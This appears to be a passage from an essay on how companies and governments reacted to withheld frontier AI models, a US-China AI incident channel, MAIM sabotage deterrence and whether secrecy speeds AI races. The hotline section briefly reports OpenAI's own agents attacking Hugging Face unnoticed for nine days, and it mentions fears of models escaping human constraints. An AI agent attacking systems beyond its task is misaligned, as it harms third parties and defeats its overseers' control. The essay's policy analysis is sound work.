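Mythos is the best case for studying reactions to a withheld model. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes a restricted OpenAI model. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), testing suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI must have been close behind before it heard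 about Mythos. Fortune (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 and attributed the speed to competition for business customers, which had little to do with hidden models.

OpenAI also copied Anthropic's caution. In May it offered a more permissive version of GPT-5.5 only to vetted cyber defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecuity model to rival Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the initiative that included this release as a response to Anthropic's. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". In October he defended Anthropic's record by noting that it had held Mythos back for four months, a figure given in Constantin's *I take responsibility*.

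DeepSeek's reaction may have had more effect on the race, since money buys computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded the company entirely from his own wealth until it raised $7.4 billion in June 2026. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that Mythos had "spooked" DeepSeek. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that Anthropic's April announcement had prompted the change. The newsletter China AI Dispatch attributes it to DeepSeek's need for computing power. Both accounts may be right, because a company that suddenly thinks it is further behind needs more chips. According to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), DeepSeek suspended a second round of fundraising in July, so it wasn't simply trying to raise money as fast as possible.

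Google's reaction is harder to attribute to withheld models alone. TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) says that Mythos and OpenAI's latest updates both left Google behind. When the article came out in August, customers had been using Fable for weeks, so Google was responding to public models as well as withheld ones.

Outsiders can also mistake secrecy for restraint. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the apparent lull in frontier AI to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Nine days later, OpenAI began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

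Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, and Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models between 9 and 18 November. (Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, gives the release date of Google's model, Gemini 4 Neon.) Companies may find it easier to agree in public that everyone should slow down than to let a competitor launch alone.

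### Chinese reactions to withheld American models

Chinese commentators mostly believed what Anthropic said about Mythos. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* (2026) surveyed their reactions and found "slightly-grudging esteem" and few loud doubts about the model's abilities. A security researcher interviewed by a Chinese technology outlet thought it sensible to let large companies fix their software first.

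They worried more about being left out. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Project Glasswing's members could learn of those flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese companies had to find them on their own. The analysts expected the gap in security technology to widen. The technology outlet Founder Park argued more broadly that once the best models are no longer on sale, companies that trail will struggle even to find out how those models work.

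A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos at a private meeting in Singapore, and the company refused. telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a *New York Times* report that the request alarmed the White House and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that by August, Chinese officials privately feared the US could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon.

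Not every Chinese reaction was fearful. When the US cut off foreign users of Fable and Mythos in June, the Hong Kong newspaper column *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) argued that the order would draw the rest of the world's attention to China's open-source models.

China has also started to guard its own models more closely. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites or apps, and that it exempts technology that is already public. The ministry promised that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

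If the final rules discourage Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models, American companies will know less about their Chinese competitors. American chip controls and accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models also gave Beijing reasons to tighten its rules, so the draft is not simply a reply to Mythos.

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If the Chinese government takes this danger seriously, it has a reason to cooperate with its rivals, but also more reason to fear their secret projects, which could destroy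 China accidentally as well as deliberately.

### The incident hotline

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The alerts would cover incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

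The governments agreed to a communication channel within a week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they would also hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The two governments' official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), have nearly the same wording, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", the U.S. president's preferred name for AI.

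The channel should help most when something has already gone wrong. Suppose agents from an American company broke into a Chinese bank during a test. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and an early message could prevent retaliation. But Washington can send that message only if it knows about the incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were responsible. For the channel between governments to work well, companies therefore need to monitor their models and quickly tell officials what they find.

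The channel covers only incidents, so neither government has to report a much stronger model that causes none.

### Deterrence that depends on being seen

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI would threaten its rivals' survival if it succeeded, and everyone's survival if it lost control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore disable the project, and a state that expected them to do so wouldn't start it.

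A state begins with espionage and may escalate to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets and, in the worst case, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because hackers can disrupt a training run and make the damage look like an ordinary fault.

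Almost every part of this scheme requires rivals to see each other's projects. They can't disable a project they don't know about, and a government that thinks its project is hidden has little reason to fear sabotage. They also have to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 15% chance that a large, unexplained training run is a bid for dominance. If it is and the state does nothing, the state loses 100 units. Sabotage would stop the project, but the state would lose 10 units from retaliation and the risk of war. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 15, so the state sabotages the project, although it is probably harmless. Now suppose inspectors are allowed in, and they would catch nine out of ten bids for dominance and never wrongly accuse a harmless project. If they find nothing, the chance that the project is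 a bid for dominance falls to 1.7%, the expected loss from doing nothing falls to 1.7, and the state leaves the project alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections as well as spying. They base this on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. They suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect code on site and report only whether a project broke the agreed limits, so that no foreign inspector would learn the project's secrets.

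Without such inspections, better security would undermine the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone was enough to spy on most AI companies. Anthropic delayed a training run in 2026 partly to make its weights harder to steal. If companies keep spies out, rival governments will see less and have fewer quiet ways to interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missile attacks and be dangerously unstable. According to the paper, mutual deterrence could slow both sides but probably could not stop progress permanently.

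### Why concealment might slow a race

Companies can't speed up in response to a rival's model they don't know exists. In 2022, Anthropic held back a chat model partly for fear of starting a race, and no competitor is known to have reacted. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard. The technology was much the same, but only OpenAI had shown the public how popular it could be.

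Showing that something is possible can help rivals more than any technical detail. Before August 1945, Soviet leaders had to weigh the cost of a bomb against the chance that it wouldn't work, but Hiroshima removed that doubt. When OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, every competitor likewise learned that more computing power and better training could produce such a result, and investors could cite the news to demand one.

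Founder Park's point about trailing companies also supports Bostrom's argument that secrecy gives a leader time for safety work. A follower that doesn't know how far behind it is may be content with its pace, as Germany's physicists were.

This argument is strongest when the secret is fully kept and rivals have no strong reason to suspect it. Those conditions are rare in AI. Thousands of people work at the leading companies, and competitors already expect each other to be developing something better, so news that a stronger model is possible surprises them less than Hiroshima surprised the world.

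### Why concealment might speed one up

A rival that knows a secret exists will try to guess what it is, and its officials usually have more to fear from underestimating a threat than from overestimating it. The Allies raced a German atomic bomb project that had stalled, and the US built missiles to match an arsenal that the Soviet Union didn't have. In both cases, knowing the truth would have given those who wanted to go more slowly a stronger argument, although it might not have persuaded everyone.

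Concealment also makes promises hard to trust. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because each side would continue for fear that the other was working in secret. Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators because companies can't rely on an agreement to slow down unless somebody can verify it. If a company could prove it had stopped training, its competitors would have a reason to stop too.

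Keeping a capability secret for years may only delay a rival's reaction. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. President Truman announced the test in September and in January 1950 ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. If Americans had seen the Soviet programme advance year by year, they might have reacted sooner but less abruptly.

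This argument is strongest when rivals know there is something to fear but can't measure it, as is now the case with most withheld AI models. The argument's weakness is that OpenAI might have hurried just as much in April 2026 if inspectors had told it exactly how good Mythos was.

These cases suggest that complete secrecy slows rivals while it lasts, but partial secrecy tends to speed them up. A company that announces a powerful model and withholds it therefore risks speeding up its rivals, even if the announcement gives defenders time to repair their software. The risk is smaller if a trusted outsider can also say roughly how strong the model is.

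### How far a nuclear analogy reaches

The nuclear cases are a good guide to how frightened governments reason about a rival's secrets, but a poorer guide to how anyone could check those secrets. Satellites can photograph a missile site, and one more missile means roughly the same thing wherever it is. They can also find a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power supply, but the same building could hold a customer-service chatbot or the strongest model in the world. A nuclear test releases radioactive particles that aircraft can collect far away, as US aircraft did in 1949, but a model can pass an important threshold without leaving any trace outside the company.

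AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium and the factories to produce it, but a thief with a model's weights needs only chips to run it on.

In other ways AI is easier to observe than nuclear weapons were. AI companies sell their older models to the public, which no government did with nuclear weapons. AI researchers also change employers more easily than nuclear scientists could change sides in the Cold War.

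Speed may be the most important difference between the missile race and the AI race. The US needed almost four years to correct its first missile estimates, and the war it feared didn't come in the meantime. If METR's current doubling time held, the length of tasks AI can complete would double nearly 11 times in that period.
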